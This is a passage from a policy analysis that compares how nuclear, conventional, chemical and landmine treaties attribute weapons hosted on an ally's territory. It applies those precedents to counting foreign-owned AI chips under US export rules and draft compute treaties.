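Japan prohibited nuclear weapons but still received American ships that carried them. Since 1967 its governments have promised not to possess nuclear weapons, make them or permit their introduction. A 1960 agreement required the United States to consult Japan before major changes in its equipment there. Japanese ministers told parliament that no nuclear weapons could have entered, since the United States had never asked for such a consultation. But the United States did not regard a port call as "introduction" and saw no need to consult, and the Japanese government avoided finding out whether the ships carried nuclear weapons. Edwin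 Reischauer, a former American ambassador, said publicly in 1981 that nuclear-armed ships had been calling all along, and in 2010 a panel appointed by Japan's foreign ministry concluded that the two governments had had a tacit understanding.

Denmark barred nuclear weapons in peacetime and likewise assumed that visiting warships complied. In 1988 its parliament voted to have the government remind each ship of the ban, and the prime minister called an election over the issue.

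The problem shrank after President George H. W. Bush announced on 27 September 1991 that the United States would remove tactical nuclear weapons from its surface ships and attack submarines. It finished doing so by mid-1992. American officials still would not discuss individual ships, but they could now say that, as a general policy, these vessels carried no nuclear weapons. A host could therefore judge a visiting destroyer by its type, which is roughly what New Zealand had asked for in 1985. Even so, no American warship visited New Zealand until the USS Sampson, a conventionally powered destroyer, in November 2016.

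That reassurance depends on American policy, which can change. In 2023 Congress directed the government to develop a new nuclear cruise missile for submarines. If the navy put it on attack submarines, which regularly visit allied ports, hosts would again be unable to tell which visiting submarines carried nuclear weapons.

### The 2017 ban treaty

The Treaty on the Prohibition of Nuclear Weapons extends the ban on hosting to any country that joins. Under Article 1(1)(g), a party must never allow the stationing, installation or deployment of nuclear weapons on its territory or anywhere under its jurisdiction or control. The negotiators discussed a ban on transit but left it out, partly because states could not verify it. A party can therefore admit a ship without knowing what it carries, as can members of most nuclear-weapon-free zones. Some of the treaty's supporters argue, however, that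 knowingly admitting a ship with nuclear weapons aboard would breach its separate ban on assistance.

Article 4(4) requires a country that joins while hosting nuclear weapons to ensure the prompt removal of any that another state owns, possesses or controls. The parties set a deadline of 90 days at their first meeting, in 2022. If Germany joined, the bombs at Büchel would have to leave within that time, and Germany would not be in breach in the meantime. American ownership alone would trigger the duty, so the NPT's argument over who controls the bombs would not matter. But the United States would have no duty under the treaty to collect them, so Germany would have to end its consent to the stationing and rely on Washington to remove them.

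NATO's members have rejected the treaty. The Netherlands, which hosts American bombs, was the only member to take part in the negotiations, and it cast the sole vote against the text. The allies argue that the treaty does not account for the security threats they face, could undermine the NPT and will not eliminate any weapons, since no nuclear power has joined. They also deny that it can create obligations for states that have not joined.

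They are right about non-parties, and right that removing the bombs from Büchel would not reduce the American arsenal. But the regional zones don't reduce arsenals either, and all five nuclear powers have still ratified the promises for Latin America. The claim that the treaty is incompatible with NATO membership is only partly convincing. Denmark and Norway have long refused to host nuclear weapons in peacetime and remain members in good standing, so the ban on stationing would not by itself force a member to leave. The ban on assisting or encouraging prohibited acts is a bigger obstacle, because a party could hardly help to plan nuclear operations in NATO's Nuclear Planning Group or ask the United States to threaten nuclear retaliation on its behalf.

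## Declarations and inspections on a host's territory

To check how many weapons one state keeps on another's soil, an inspecting state needs the owner to reveal what it has there and the host to let foreign inspectors in. In 1987 the United States could tell Moscow how many cruise missiles it kept at Greenham Common in England, but only Britain could let Soviet inspectors into the country, and only the United States could open its bunkers to them. START barred permanent bases abroad for the weapons it covered and gave neither side a right to inspect on foreign territory. The INF and CFE treaties needed such a right because many of the weapons they covered stood on allies' territory.

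### Hosts outside the INF Treaty

The INF Treaty had only two parties at signature, so it could not bind the third countries where some of the banned missiles were located. The table shows how many were in those countries on 1 November 1987, according to the treaty data compiled in *Implementing the INF-Treaty*.

| Owner | Missiles on allies' territory | All missiles covered |
|---|---|---|
| United States | 457 (West Germany 194, Britain 119, Italy 108, Belgium 36) | 859 |
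| Soviet Union | 146 (East Germany 107, Czechoslovakia 39) | 1,836 |

More than half of the American missiles were on allied territory, including all 429 that were deployed. Only 8 per cent of the Soviet missiles were abroad. Moscow therefore depended on host countries' consent to inspections far more than Washington did.

The American declaration also caused some concern in the West German government because it listed 120 deployed Pershing IIs in the country, not the official 108. The higher figure included missiles held in reserve.

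On 11 December 1987, three days after the treaty's signing, the United States and its five basing countries signed an agreement in Brussels. The text is in the Foreign and Commonwealth Office's *Agreement among the United States of America and the Kingdom of Belgium* (1991). The hosts agreed to admit Soviet inspectors but took on no other duties under the treaty. The United States remained "fully responsible" to Moscow for its bases in their countries. An inspection in Britain would have gone as follows:

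1. The Soviet Union notified the United States, which immediately passed the inspectors' names and flight plan to Britain.
2. Britain approved the flight within 90 minutes, and the team landed at Greenham Common, the British point of entry.
3. The Soviet team named the site it wanted to see. The United States told Britain at least an hour before the team set off.
4. Britain chose the route and gave the clearances the team needed to arrive within nine hours of naming the site.
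5. Escorts chosen by the United States stayed with the team throughout. Britain could nominate one or more of them.
6. The inspection lasted up to 24 hours, with a possible extension of eight. Britain could ask the United States for a briefing afterwards.

Britain had no right to refuse an individual inspection. It could object to an inspector within 15 days of receiving the list of names, but only if that person had a criminal record in Britain or the United States or had been expelled from either country. The United States then had to bar the inspector on Britain's behalf. In the first three years, the treaty allowed each side 20 short-notice inspections a year, with no more than half of them in any one basing country.

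Each host also exchanged diplomatic notes with the power whose inspectors it would admit. Belgium and the Soviet Union exchanged theirs on 19 February 1988, according to a paper of the Belgian Chamber of Representatives. The notes recorded the host's consent and the inspecting power's promise to respect the host's laws. The White House told the Senate that the notes did not affect the two superpowers' obligations to each other. If Belgium had turned Soviet inspectors away, it would have broken its commitments to both Washington and Moscow, but the United States would have been responsible for the breach of the INF Treaty.

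The Soviet Union signed a matching agreement with East Germany and Czechoslovakia on the same day. The East German law gazette, the Gesetzblatt der DDR, published it as *Abkommen zwischen der Deutschen Demokratischen Republik, der Union der Sozialistischen Sowjetrepubliken* (1989). American inspectors would enter through the airports at Leipzig and Prague. The Soviet Union chose the escorts, and the agreement's definition of an escort gave the hosts no right to nominate any. If a host believed an inspection endangered its rights or interests, it could ask the Soviet Union to protect them.

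Both agreements required the hosts' consent to any change in the inspection rules that directly affected them. The Western agreement ran for 13 years from June 1988, while the Eastern one was to last as long as inspections continued on the hosts' territory, according to the Gesetzblatt der DDR.

The Czechoslovak party newspaper said the Eastern agreement allowed about 400 American inspections in the three countries, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Czechoslovakia OKs Missile Inspection*. By then the Soviet Union had already begun to withdraw its missiles. A country still counted as a host after an early withdrawal, because the treaty text published by the Arms Control Association covers any country where such missiles stood at any time after 1 November 1987.

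When the Soviet Union collapsed, some of its inspection sites ended up in newly independent states. Atomic Archive's *Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces Treaty* lists six successor states with such sites. The United States regarded them as successors to the treaty, so they did not need basing agreements. Turkmenistan and Uzbekistan had one site each and, with the other parties' agreement, took no part in the treaty's commission or in inspections.

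### Inspecting American tanks in Germany

The owner and the host were both parties to the CFE Treaty, so it could bind them directly. The Federation of American Scientists' *Protocol on Inspection* (1990) makes the owner fully responsible for its equipment abroad and requires the host to cooperate. Suppose Russia had wanted to inspect an American unit in Bavaria in the late 1990s, and the United States had declared 50 tanks there.

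1. Russia notifies Germany and the United States simultaneously, at least 36 hours before its team arrives. The notice names the inspectors and the airport but not the base.
2. Up to nine inspectors land. Between one and 16 hours later, they name the base.
3. Neither Germany nor the United States can refuse, because this is a declared site. They can delay the visit only for reasons beyond their control or because too many other inspections are under way. The team must normally reach the base within nine hours.
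4. If the base holds only American equipment, an American representative takes charge of the escorts at the gate, and the United States takes over the rights and duties of the inspected state. German officials remain among the escorts unless the two governments agree otherwise.
5. The Americans explain any difference from their last declaration. If only 44 of the 50 tanks are present, they must say where the other six are.
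6. The inspectors count the tanks and write a report, to which the United States can add comments.

The six missing tanks are 12 per cent of the declared number. If more than 15 per cent had been missing, the inspectors could have gone on to the place in Germany where the Americans said the tanks were. If there had been surplus tanks, the Americans would have had to explain where they came from, when they arrived and how long they would stay. At a base with both German and American tanks, each country would have accounted for its own.

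The visit counted toward the quota of inspections that the United States had to accept, not toward Germany's. A state's quota depended on its number of "objects of verification", which were mostly military units and storage sites. Once the treaty's reductions were complete and checked, each state had to accept inspections of 15 per cent of its objects a year.

Suppose there were 400 objects in Germany, 300 German and 100 American, and the other parties could have inspected 60 a year. Since a quarter of the objects were American, at most 15 of the inspections could have been of American objects.

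The protocol also allowed challenge inspections, in which a team could search an area of up to 65 square kilometres for undeclared equipment. In this example, Germany would have had to accept up to 13 a year. It could refuse any particular request within two hours, but then had to give "all reasonable assurance" that the area contained no treaty-limited equipment. A refused request did not count against any quota. The United States exercised the inspected state's rights for buildings that its forces used by agreement with Germany, and inspectors could enter them only with an American representative among the escorts.

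A challenge inspection counted against Germany's quota even if the inspectors were looking for American tanks. Each search for hidden American equipment therefore left one fewer inspection for declared German units. This was a weakness in the quota rules, because searches for an owner's hidden tanks used up the host's quota instead of the owner's.

The CFE arrangement was simpler than the INF one because a single treaty gave the inspecting state rights against both the weapons' owner and the host. It worked only where the host had joined the treaty. Russia has left the CFE Treaty and NATO's members have suspended it, so neither side now has to admit the other's inspectors under it.

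### Who has to declare the weapons

Inspectors need a declaration to compare with what they find. Treaties differ on whether the owner, the host or both must provide it.

| Treaty | What the owner reports | What the host reports about another state's weapons |
|---|---|---|
| INF | Numbers and locations, including those abroad | Nothing |
| CFE (1990) | Its equipment anywhere in the treaty area | No separate count |
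| Adapted CFE (never in force) | Its ground equipment, by host country | All ground equipment on its territory |
| Chemical Weapons Convention | Location, quantity and inventory of what it owns or possesses | Weapons on its territory that another state owns and possesses |
| 2017 nuclear ban treaty | Whether it owns, possesses or controls any | Whether there are any on its territory |

The Chemical Weapons Convention, in force since 1997, includes nearly every state. Article III requires each party to declare whether there are chemical weapons anywhere under its jurisdiction or control. The party must also report weapons on its territory that another state owns and possesses, even if they are in a place under that state's jurisdiction or control. A host therefore cannot leave foreign weapons out of its declaration by arguing that it has no authority over the base. The host must also make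 every effort to have such weapons removed within a year.

The United States removed its chemical shells from West Germany in 1990, before the convention existed. If the shells had still been there in 1997, the United States would have had to declare them as the owner, and Germany would have had to report them as the host.

Under Article 2 of the nuclear ban treaty, which is also in force, each party must declare whether its territory holds nuclear weapons that another state owns, possesses or controls, but not how many. If Germany joined, it would have to answer yes because of the bombs at Büchel, but the United States would still not have to declare anything, so nobody could compare the two countries' figures.

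### Comparing two declarations

When the owner and the host both report the same weapons, as the adapted CFE Treaty would have required, other states have to match the two reports before adding them up. Suppose State A owns 100 missiles and reports 60 at home and 40 in State B. State B reports 50 missiles of its own, all at home, and 37 that belong to A.

| Missiles | A's report | B's report |
|---|---|---|
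| A's missiles in A | 60 | – |
| A's missiles in B | 40 | 37 |
| B's missiles in B | – | 50 |

Adding all the entries gives 187, which is too high because most of A's missiles in B appear twice. To remove the duplicates, an analyst matches entries with the same owner, location and type, and preferably the same serial number. If all 37 of B's entries match missiles on A's list, the lists contain 147 undisputed missiles (60 + 37 + 50), plus three that A reports in B but B does not. The total is 150 if A is right about those three.

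The three missiles could have an innocent explanation, such as A moving them between the dates of the two reports. It would be more serious if B had reported 43 of A's missiles, because A might then own 103. If so, A would be violating a ceiling of 100, and its own declaration would not show it.

Comparing serial numbers can reveal errors that comparing totals would miss. If A and B each reported 40 missiles, but four serial numbers on each list were missing from the other, the totals would still match.

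Comparing the host's declaration with the owner's is useful only if the host has done its own count. A host that copies the owner's figures will always agree with them, and two allies can agree on a false number. West Germany's surprise at the Pershing figure suggests that a host may not know exactly what is on an ally's base. Inspections are therefore necessary even when the two declarations match.

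Two states' declarations can also differ widely because neither state knows the true number. The Chemical Weapons Convention requires declarations both from a state that abandoned chemical weapons abroad and from the state where it left them. Japan left chemical shells in China at the end of the Second World War. China estimated that there were about two million, while an early Japanese estimate was about 700,000. Most of the shells were buried, so neither government could check its figure until workers dug them up.

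### American landmines on allies' territory

The 1997 convention banning anti-personnel mines shows how a host can leave foreign weapons out of its declarations. The convention is still in force, although Finland, Poland and the three Baltic states have withdrawn. Each party must report and destroy all stocks it owns, possesses or has "under its jurisdiction or control". The United States never joined but stored mines in several countries that did.

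Germany, Japan, Qatar and Britain (on Diego Garcia) said that the American mines stored on their territory were not under their jurisdiction or control. On that reading, they had no duty to report or destroy the mines. The United States had no such duty either, because it was not a party to the Mine Ban Treaty. A stockpile could therefore be stored on a party's territory without any state having to declare it.

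The hosts could reasonably argue that they did not control the mines, because the United States owned them and American forces guarded them. Their argument that they lacked jurisdiction was weaker. A state normally has jurisdiction over all its territory, and it does not give that up entirely by agreeing to limit its powers inside a foreign base. The convention's wording also makes either jurisdiction or control sufficient.

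Norway instead agreed with the United States that it would remove the American mines by 1 March 2003, Norway's own deadline for destroying its stocks. The United States met that deadline, and it also removed its mines from Italy and Spain.

A party to the nuclear ban treaty could not make the argument that Germany and the others used. The treaty requires each party to declare weapons "in its territory or in any place under its jurisdiction or control", so a party would have to declare a foreign bomb on its soil.

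## How current chip rules and treaty proposals treat foreign-owned AI chips

No treaty requires states to declare the AI chips they own or host, so the public figures come from outside researchers. Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI development, publishes one estimate of these chips by location and another by owner.

### Chips by location and by owner

Epoch AI's *Geopolitics of AI*, in an update of October 2026, estimates that 72 per cent of the AI computing power supplied since 2022 is in the United States and about 10 per cent is in China, including chips that China makes itself. Epoch's researchers based the estimate on customs records and domestic production data. The American share is rising. Banyan Hill's *Chart of the Week*, an investment newsletter that relays Epoch's data, gives it as 60 to 63 per cent in each year from 2022 to 2024 and 78 per cent in the first half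 of 2026.

These shares depend on the unit. According to the newsletter, China received 18 per cent of the world's AI chips by number but less than 10 per cent of the computing power, because its chips are weaker on average. China's share would be nearly twice as large under a treaty that counted chips as under one that counted H100-equivalents, which express each chip's power as a number of Nvidia H100s.

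Epoch AI estimates that five American companies (Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle) owned 71 per cent of the world's AI computing power at the end of 2025, up from 63 per cent in early 2024. It based its ownership figures on company disclosures and analysts' estimates. Epoch AI's *AI Chip Owners* credits rented chips to the cloud company and not to its customer, assigns jointly owned chips without strict legal criteria, and leaves out chips smuggled into China. The published figures are medians from a statistical model, and the range around some companies' holdings is wide.

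The 72 and 71 per cent figures are close by coincidence. The ownership figure covers only five companies, omitting other American owners such as CoreWeave and SpaceX, and it ends six months earlier. Subtracting one figure from the other therefore does not show how many American-owned chips are abroad. To calculate that, a researcher would need the total American-owned share and the share of chips in the United States that foreigners own. For example, suppose American companies owned 80 per cent of the world's computing power, and foreigners owned 3 of the 72 percentage points located in the United States. American companies would then own 69 points at home and the remaining 11 abroad.

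The United States leads by a wide margin whether chips are counted by location or by owner. The choice matters more for hosts such as Malaysia, which has large data centres but no company among the leading chip owners. It also matters for China, because Chinese companies use many chips they neither own nor host. *Trends in AI Supercomputers* (2025) cautions that a supercomputer's location does not necessarily determine who uses it. *Remote Access Buys Six Months of AI Lead*, from the Chinese technology and policy newsletter ChinaTalk, estimates that chips rented abroad made up about a fifth of China's computing supply in November 2026, a share that a count by location would miss.

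All the Chinese figures are rough. In April the same newsletter had put the rented share at more than a third. Its article *How Much Compute Does China Have?* gave a total of about 2.8 million H100-equivalents but claimed accuracy only to within an order of magnitude. Much of the uncertainty comes from smuggling. Epoch AI estimates that smugglers brought between 290,000 and 1.6 million H100-equivalents into China through 2025, with a median of 660,000.

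### Data centres that involve several countries

In May 2025 the American and Emirati governments announced a data-centre campus in Abu Dhabi with a planned power supply of five gigawatts. Under the plan for its first large cluster, Stargate UAE, the Emirati company G42 would build the facility and the American companies OpenAI and Oracle would operate it. How an owner-based rule counted the chips would depend on which of these companies, or which outside investor, bought them. The American government also has some control over the shipments, because *Controls In The Cloud* (Holland & Knight, 2026) explains that advanced chips sent to the United Arab Emirates need an American export licence unless only preapproved entities are involved.

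Chips owned by a company in one country and located in another can have a customer from a third, as a site at Batam in Indonesia shows. Oracle, an American company, reportedly agreed to lease 100,000 chips to the Chinese company Tencent for five years. It cancelled the lease in early November 2026 after American officials expressed concern, according to ChinaTalk. If Oracle owned those chips and they were at Batam, they would have had an American owner, an Indonesian location and a Chinese user.

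In Johor, Malaysia, it can be hard to identify who owns the chips. DayOne runs the two largest of the sites Epoch tracks that have links to Chinese tenants. It earns 69 per cent of its revenue from a single customer, probably ByteDance, the Chinese parent of TikTok. But a company that runs a data centre may supply only the building, power and cooling, while a tenant or a leasing firm owns the chips. ChinaTalk counts about 700,000 H100-equivalents of capacity added at the Johor and Batam sites between January and October 2026, so misidentifying the chips' owner would change a national total considerably.

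### The two caps of the Diffusion Framework

In January 2025 the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), the part of the US Commerce Department that runs export controls, published the Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion. The rule limited hosts by capping the chips that could go to most countries, and limited owners by capping the share of their chips that certain companies could keep abroad.

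The country cap exempted 18 close allies, while China and other countries under arms embargoes faced stricter controls. Every other country could receive chips with a combined "total processing performance" (TPP) of up to 790 million through 2027. A chip's TPP is the number of operations it can perform per second, in trillions, multiplied by the length in bits of the numbers it works on. An H100 performs 990 trillion operations a second on 16-bit numbers, so its TPP is 15,840 and the cap came to about 50,000 H100s.

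The company caps applied to firms with headquarters in the United States or one of the allied countries that obtained a special approval, called universal validated end-user status. They set three limits:

- no more than 25 per cent of the company's total computing power could be outside the United States and the allied countries;
- no more than 7 per cent could be in any one country outside that group;
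- an American company also had to keep at least 50 per cent in the United States.

An approved American company with a million H100-equivalents would have had to keep 500,000 in the United States. It could have put up to 250,000 outside the allied group, including up to 70,000 in Malaysia. Those 70,000 chips would have exceeded Malaysia's entire country cap, but they would not have counted toward it, while chips that a Malaysian firm imported under an ordinary licence would have.

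The adapted CFE Treaty would have counted an American tank in Poland against both an American and a Polish ceiling. The Diffusion Framework would have counted a chip in Malaysia against either its owner's cap or Malaysia's, depending on the kind of approval the owner had, so a country's cap would not have limited the total number of chips in that country.

The company caps also differed from arms control ceilings because they were percentages. If the American company had bought another 100,000 H100-equivalents for a data centre in Virginia, it could have placed 7,000 more in Malaysia. The rule would have kept most of the company's chips in the United States and allied countries without limiting how many it had in total.

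Exporters would have had to comply with most of the rule from 15 May 2025, according to Sandler, Travis & Rosenberg, a trade law firm. BIS announced that month that it would not enforce the rule. Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) reports that the rule stayed in the regulations until November 2026, when BIS formally removed most of it. People often date the rescission from the May 2025 announcement instead.

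### What replaced it

The new rule took effect on 19 November 2026. It sets no national quotas and instead requires licences for particular transactions. Together with an older requirement that remains in force, it uses three tests:

- **Destination.** Advanced chips going to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand or Brazil need a licence. Recipients with headquarters in the United States are exempt if the exporter reports the shipments monthly, according to Katten's *Commerce Department Releases New Export Rules For Advanced AI Chips* (2026).
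- **The recipient's headquarters.** A company needs a licence to receive the chips if it or its ultimate parent has its headquarters in China, Macau or another arms-embargoed country, even if the company itself is somewhere else. Greenberg Traurig, a law firm, traces this requirement to November 2023, and BIS (2026) confirmed in May that it still applied.
- **The customer's headquarters.** Suppliers need a licence if they know that a data centre will give companies from those countries access to more than 12 million TPP, or roughly 760 H100s.

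Under these tests, an American company could send 10,000 H100s to its own data centre in Johor without a licence, as long as the exporter reported the shipment. A Malaysian company would need a licence for the same chips, and so would ByteDance, even if it kept them in Malaysia. ByteDance and Alibaba applied to put 1.12 million Nvidia H200s in their own data centres in Malaysia, Indonesia and Thailand, and BIS returned the applications without acting on them, according to a congressional disclosure that ChinaTalk cites.

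If the American company later rented 1,000 of its Johor H100s to a Chinese firm, it would need a licence, because their combined TPP is 15.84 million. The rule adds up sites that share work over a network, so the company would still need a licence if it split the chips between two linked data centres. National Law Review's *BIS Targets Remote Access to Advanced Computing* (2026) notes that chips already installed abroad can need a new authorisation when their use changes. A tank's place in the CFE accounts depended on its owner, its location and whether it was in storage, but a rental contract can change a chip's treatment under the American rule even if its owner and location stay the same.

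This is a recent change in American policy. BIS had earlier advised that companies providing computing capacity export nothing to their customers, according to WilmerHale's *US Government Restricts Remote Access To Advanced AI Chips* (2026). The new control exempts chips used only for commercial recommender systems, such as those that choose which videos to show. ChinaTalk points out that, given DayOne's main customer, this exemption could be very large if BIS reads it broadly. The control also does not cover data centres in the United States, so a Chinese company can still rent chips in Virginia.

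Treaty drafters could use the headquarters test to decide which state a company belongs to. The test follows the chain of ownership up to the ultimate parent, so it treats a Singaporean subsidiary of a Chinese company as Chinese. If China accepted the test in a treaty, it could insist that American subsidiaries' chips in Singapore count as American. The test works less well for joint ventures. If an American and an Emirati company each own half of a data centre, there may be no single ultimate parent, and a treaty would have to divide the chips or assign them by another criterion, such as who manages them.

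American export law also has the advantage over a treaty that it can apply to chips abroad without the host government's signature. BIS can attach conditions to these chips because they depend on American technology, and companies that ignore the conditions risk losing future supplies. A treaty between the United States and China would not bind Malaysia unless Malaysia joined it or made a separate agreement, as the INF Treaty's basing countries did.

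### Attribution wording in draft agreements

The proposals for a compute agreement deal more with how chips may be used than with who owns them. *A Tentative Draft of a Treaty, with Annotations*, published on the website of the book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, would ban the development of artificial superintelligence, meaning AI capable of destroying humanity. In Article I, each party undertakes to prevent such development "within their borders and jurisdictions". Article IV bans each party and "any entity within its jurisdiction" from conducting training runs of more than 10²⁴ computing operations. Under Article V, each party must ensure that all large chip clusters "within their jurisdiction" are in declared facilities, where a new international agency would monitor them.

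Article II defines AI chips and clusters but not jurisdiction. International law recognises a state's jurisdiction over its territory and, more narrowly, over its nationals and companies abroad. If an American company trained a banned model in Johor, Malaysia would clearly be responsible because the training happened in its territory. The United States would be responsible too if "entity within its jurisdiction" includes American companies abroad. The phrase "borders and jurisdictions" suggests that the drafters meant jurisdiction to extend beyond territory, since "borders" would otherwise have been enough.

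The draft treaty sets no national ceiling on chips, so it does no harm if two states are both responsible for the same data centre. But each government might read "jurisdiction or control" narrowly and leave the declaration to the other. Germany and Japan read the phrase narrowly when they declined to declare American landmines on their soil. The treaty could prevent this by requiring the host state to declare every cluster on its territory, whoever owns it, and the owner's home state to declare its companies' clusters abroad.

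The commentary on the *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* website adds to the uncertainty. It allows large data centres to stay where they are, "under private ownership", overseen by the "domestic government" and the international agency. For an American-owned data centre in Johor, the domestic government is presumably Malaysia's. But the commentary also describes the tools states have for finding undeclared chips "owned domestically", which would leave out the American-owned chips in Johor.

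Ownership matters more in Article I, which allows only parties to "own or operate AI chips" that could lead to superintelligence if nobody supervised them. Only states can be parties, but the commentary rules out a reading that would exclude private companies, so "Parties" must include companies that belong to them. The treaty would then need a test for which state a company belongs to. If the United Arab Emirates did not join, for instance, someone would have to decide whether an Emirati-owned cluster in Texas belonged to a non-party and was therefore forbidden, even though the United States could monitor it.

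The draft's definition of a cluster also creates a problem when the chips are in two countries. A cluster falls under Article V if its combined power exceeds 16 H100s, and chips in different buildings form one cluster if they have a fast enough connection or work together. Ten H100s in Johor linked to ten in Singapore would be a cluster of 20, but neither government would have more than 16 on its territory. The American export rule also adds up linked sites, but avoids this problem by putting the duty on the supplier or operator rather than a host government.

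*An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) proposes a closely related agreement with the same training limit. It was written by researchers at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which campaigns for a halt to the development of superintelligence. The United States and China would lead a coalition whose members' police and intelligence services would work together to locate existing chips. Whether the owner's or the host's government had to declare a chip would matter less, because the coalition would try to find every chip either way. It would matter again if a host refused entry and the coalition had to decide which government had broken the agreement.

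Under the Secure Chips Agreement, which Haydn Belfield proposed in 2025 and modelled on the NPT, a country could not import advanced chips unless an international agency had certified its system for regulating AI. An American company therefore could not ship chips to its own data centre in an uncertified country. The United States argues that it has not transferred its bombs in Germany because it keeps control of them, but a similar argument would not exempt chips from an import ban, which applies when a chip crosses the border even if its owner stays the same.

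### Ways to check the number of chips

Large data centres are hard to hide because of their size and power use. The commentary on the *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* website estimates that intelligence agencies could probably find sites with as few as 10,000 H100-equivalents. It describes detection as uncertain at 1,000 and likely to be difficult below 100. The draft's threshold is far lower still, at 16. For smaller sites, inspectors would have to rely on the host's police powers, sales records, compulsory reporting and interviews with technicians who build data centres.

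Finding a building does not reveal how many chips are in it or who owns them. Article V of the draft would let the agency check inventories in person and demand records of each transfer. Devices on the chips could one day report where the chips are or how they are used, but the commentary cites an estimate that it would take two to five years to develop versions that could withstand tampering by a capable state.

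Trade statistics already allow a crude version of the comparison between owner and host declarations. China recorded $3.8 billion of server imports from Malaysia in 2024 and 2025, while Malaysia recorded only $0.6 billion of such exports to China. Epoch AI finds the gap consistent with more than $3 billion worth of smuggled chips. Customs offices can also classify the same goods differently, so a mismatch justifies an investigation but doesn't prove smuggling.

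Governments are beginning to collect the records needed for a better comparison. American exporters must now file monthly reports of their exempt chip shipments to American-owned recipients in Malaysia. In November 2026 Malaysia's trade minister said that data centres there would have to disclose their chip imports and power use, according to The Vanguard USA's *BIS Rule Targets Remote Access to US AI Chips Abroad* (2026). If the two governments exchanged these records, with serial numbers, they could check how many American-owned chips had reached Malaysia.

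## Counting foreign-owned AI chips under each treaty rule

An invented example with three states shows how much the choice of counting rule can matter for chips. State A owns the most chips. Its ally, State B, has cheap electricity, so companies from A and from A's rival, State C, have built data centres there. The table gives the number of chips in millions of H100-equivalents, the unit used throughout this example.

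| | In A | In B | In C | Owner's total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A's chips | 8.0 | 2.0 | 0 | 10.0 |
| B's chips | 0 | 0.5 | 0 | 0.5 |
| C's chips | 0 | 0.5 | 3.0 | 3.5 |
| Host's total | 8.0 | 3.0 | 3.0 | 14.0 |

Suppose a treaty caps each state at 9.0 million chips. A is 1.0 million over the cap if it applies to chips that a state's companies own, but 1.0 million under it if it applies to chips on a state's soil. B and C comply either way.

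The example leaves out four complications. B might seize the foreign chips, companies might rent computing time to customers abroad, governments might disagree about which state a company belongs to, and a fourth state outside the treaty might host chips. The statements below about what each state would do or prefer are inferences from the invented figures, not actual government positions.

### The results

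Some of the rules need more ceilings, so suppose A and B share a group ceiling of 10.8 million, and B has a territorial ceiling of 2.5 million, which it may temporarily exceed by 0.5 million. START's exemption for existing allied arrangements applied to transfers, but a compute agreement could use a similar cut-off date to exclude chips that A already had in B.

| Rule | Closest precedent | Count | Result |
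|---|---|---|---|
| Owner's ceiling of 9.0 | START | A 10.0 | A is 1.0 over |
| Host's ceiling of 9.0 | Territorial half of the adapted CFE Treaty | A 8.0, B 3.0, C 3.0 | All comply |
| Group ceiling of 10.8, by owner | 1990 CFE Treaty | A and B 10.5 | They comply |
| Group ceiling of 10.8, by location | None | A and B 11.0 | They are 0.2 over |
| Two ledgers: 9.0 for what A owns, 2.5 for what is in B | Adapted CFE Treaty | A 10.0, B 3.0 | A is 1.0 over and B is 0.5 over |
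| Two ledgers with the temporary allowance | Adapted CFE Treaty | A 10.0, B 3.0 | B complies, but A is still 1.0 over |
| Ban on basing abroad, with an owner's ceiling of 9.0 | START | A 10.0 | 2.5 must leave B, and A is still 1.0 over |
| Owner's ceiling of 9.0, with A's existing chips in B exempt | START's British exception | A 8.0 | A complies |
| Ban on hosting in B | Nuclear-weapon-free zones | B 0.5 | 2.5 must leave B, but A and C have no ceiling |

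### What each state would do

A state that exceeds a ceiling will usually look for the easiest way to lower its count. The next table shows how the totals change if A moves, sells or scraps 1.0 million chips.

| A's action | A owns | In A | B owns | In B | All chips |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 10.0 | 8.0 | 0.5 | 3.0 | 14.0 |
| Ships 1.0 home from B | 10.0 | 9.0 | 0.5 | 2.0 | 14.0 |
| Ships 1.0 from home to B | 10.0 | 7.0 | 0.5 | 4.0 | 14.0 |
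| Sells 1.0 in B to B's companies | 9.0 | 8.0 | 1.5 | 3.0 | 14.0 |
| Scraps 1.0 in B | 9.0 | 8.0 | 0.5 | 2.0 | 13.0 |

Under an owner's ceiling, A could comply most easily by having its companies sell 1.0 million chips to companies in B and immediately rent them back, so the chips would keep doing the same work. The United States similarly lowered its tank count under the CFE Treaty by giving tanks to allies, but it could no longer use them. C would favour an owner's ceiling because it restricts A and leaves C a lot of room, but it would also want a ban on sales to allies. B would gain from the sales, and A's companies would oppose the ceiling.

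Under a host's ceiling, A would build its next data centres in B. The rule would give companies another reason to build abroad, which some already want to do. The Carnegie Endowment (2026) reports that limits on grid capacity, permitting rules and political opposition are making it harder to build in the United States, while Gulf states offer energy and capital. If all three states had a host's ceiling of 9.0 million chips, A's companies could own 9.0 million at home and another 8.0 million in B, for a total of 17.0 million, nearly twice the ceiling. A would therefore favour the rule and C would oppose it. B would welcome the investment until it reached its own ceiling, and would then have to choose between foreign companies and its own.

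A group ceiling removes the advantage of selling chips to an ally. A and B's combined total, counted by owner, stays at 10.5 million whatever they ship or sell to each other. They could lower it only by scrapping chips or selling them outside the group, so C would probably like this rule. It would also settle an argument like the one the Soviet Union had with the United States over British and French missiles, because B's 0.5 million would count on A's side. B has the most to lose, since A already uses 10.0 million of the 10.8 million allowed and B could add only 0.3 million.

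If the group ceiling counted chips by location, C's 0.5 million chips in B would count toward A and B's total. C could then push its rivals over their limit by building more data centres in B, and B would have to turn away C's companies to prevent it. The CFE Treaty avoided this problem by counting a tank toward its owner's group even when it was on the other group's territory.

With two ledgers, a single sale or shipment is not enough. Selling 1.0 million chips in B to B's companies would solve A's problem but not B's. Shipping them home would solve only B's. A could satisfy both ceilings without scrapping anything by selling 1.0 million of its chips in B and shipping another 0.5 million home, but only if B's ceiling for its own companies had room for the sale. If B's national ceiling were 0.5 million, A would have to scrap chips or sell them to C. B would dislike having a limit on foreign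 investment, but the rule would also give it influence, because it could decide how to divide the room for 2.0 million foreign chips, above its own 0.5 million, between A and C.

The temporary allowance would let B keep its extra 0.5 million chips. B and the owners would describe the surplus as temporary and keep renewing it, since the adapted CFE Treaty set no maximum length for such deployments. States that host no foreign chips would gain nothing from the allowance and would want a deadline. The allowance would not help A with its own excess, because national ceilings still applied during temporary deployments.

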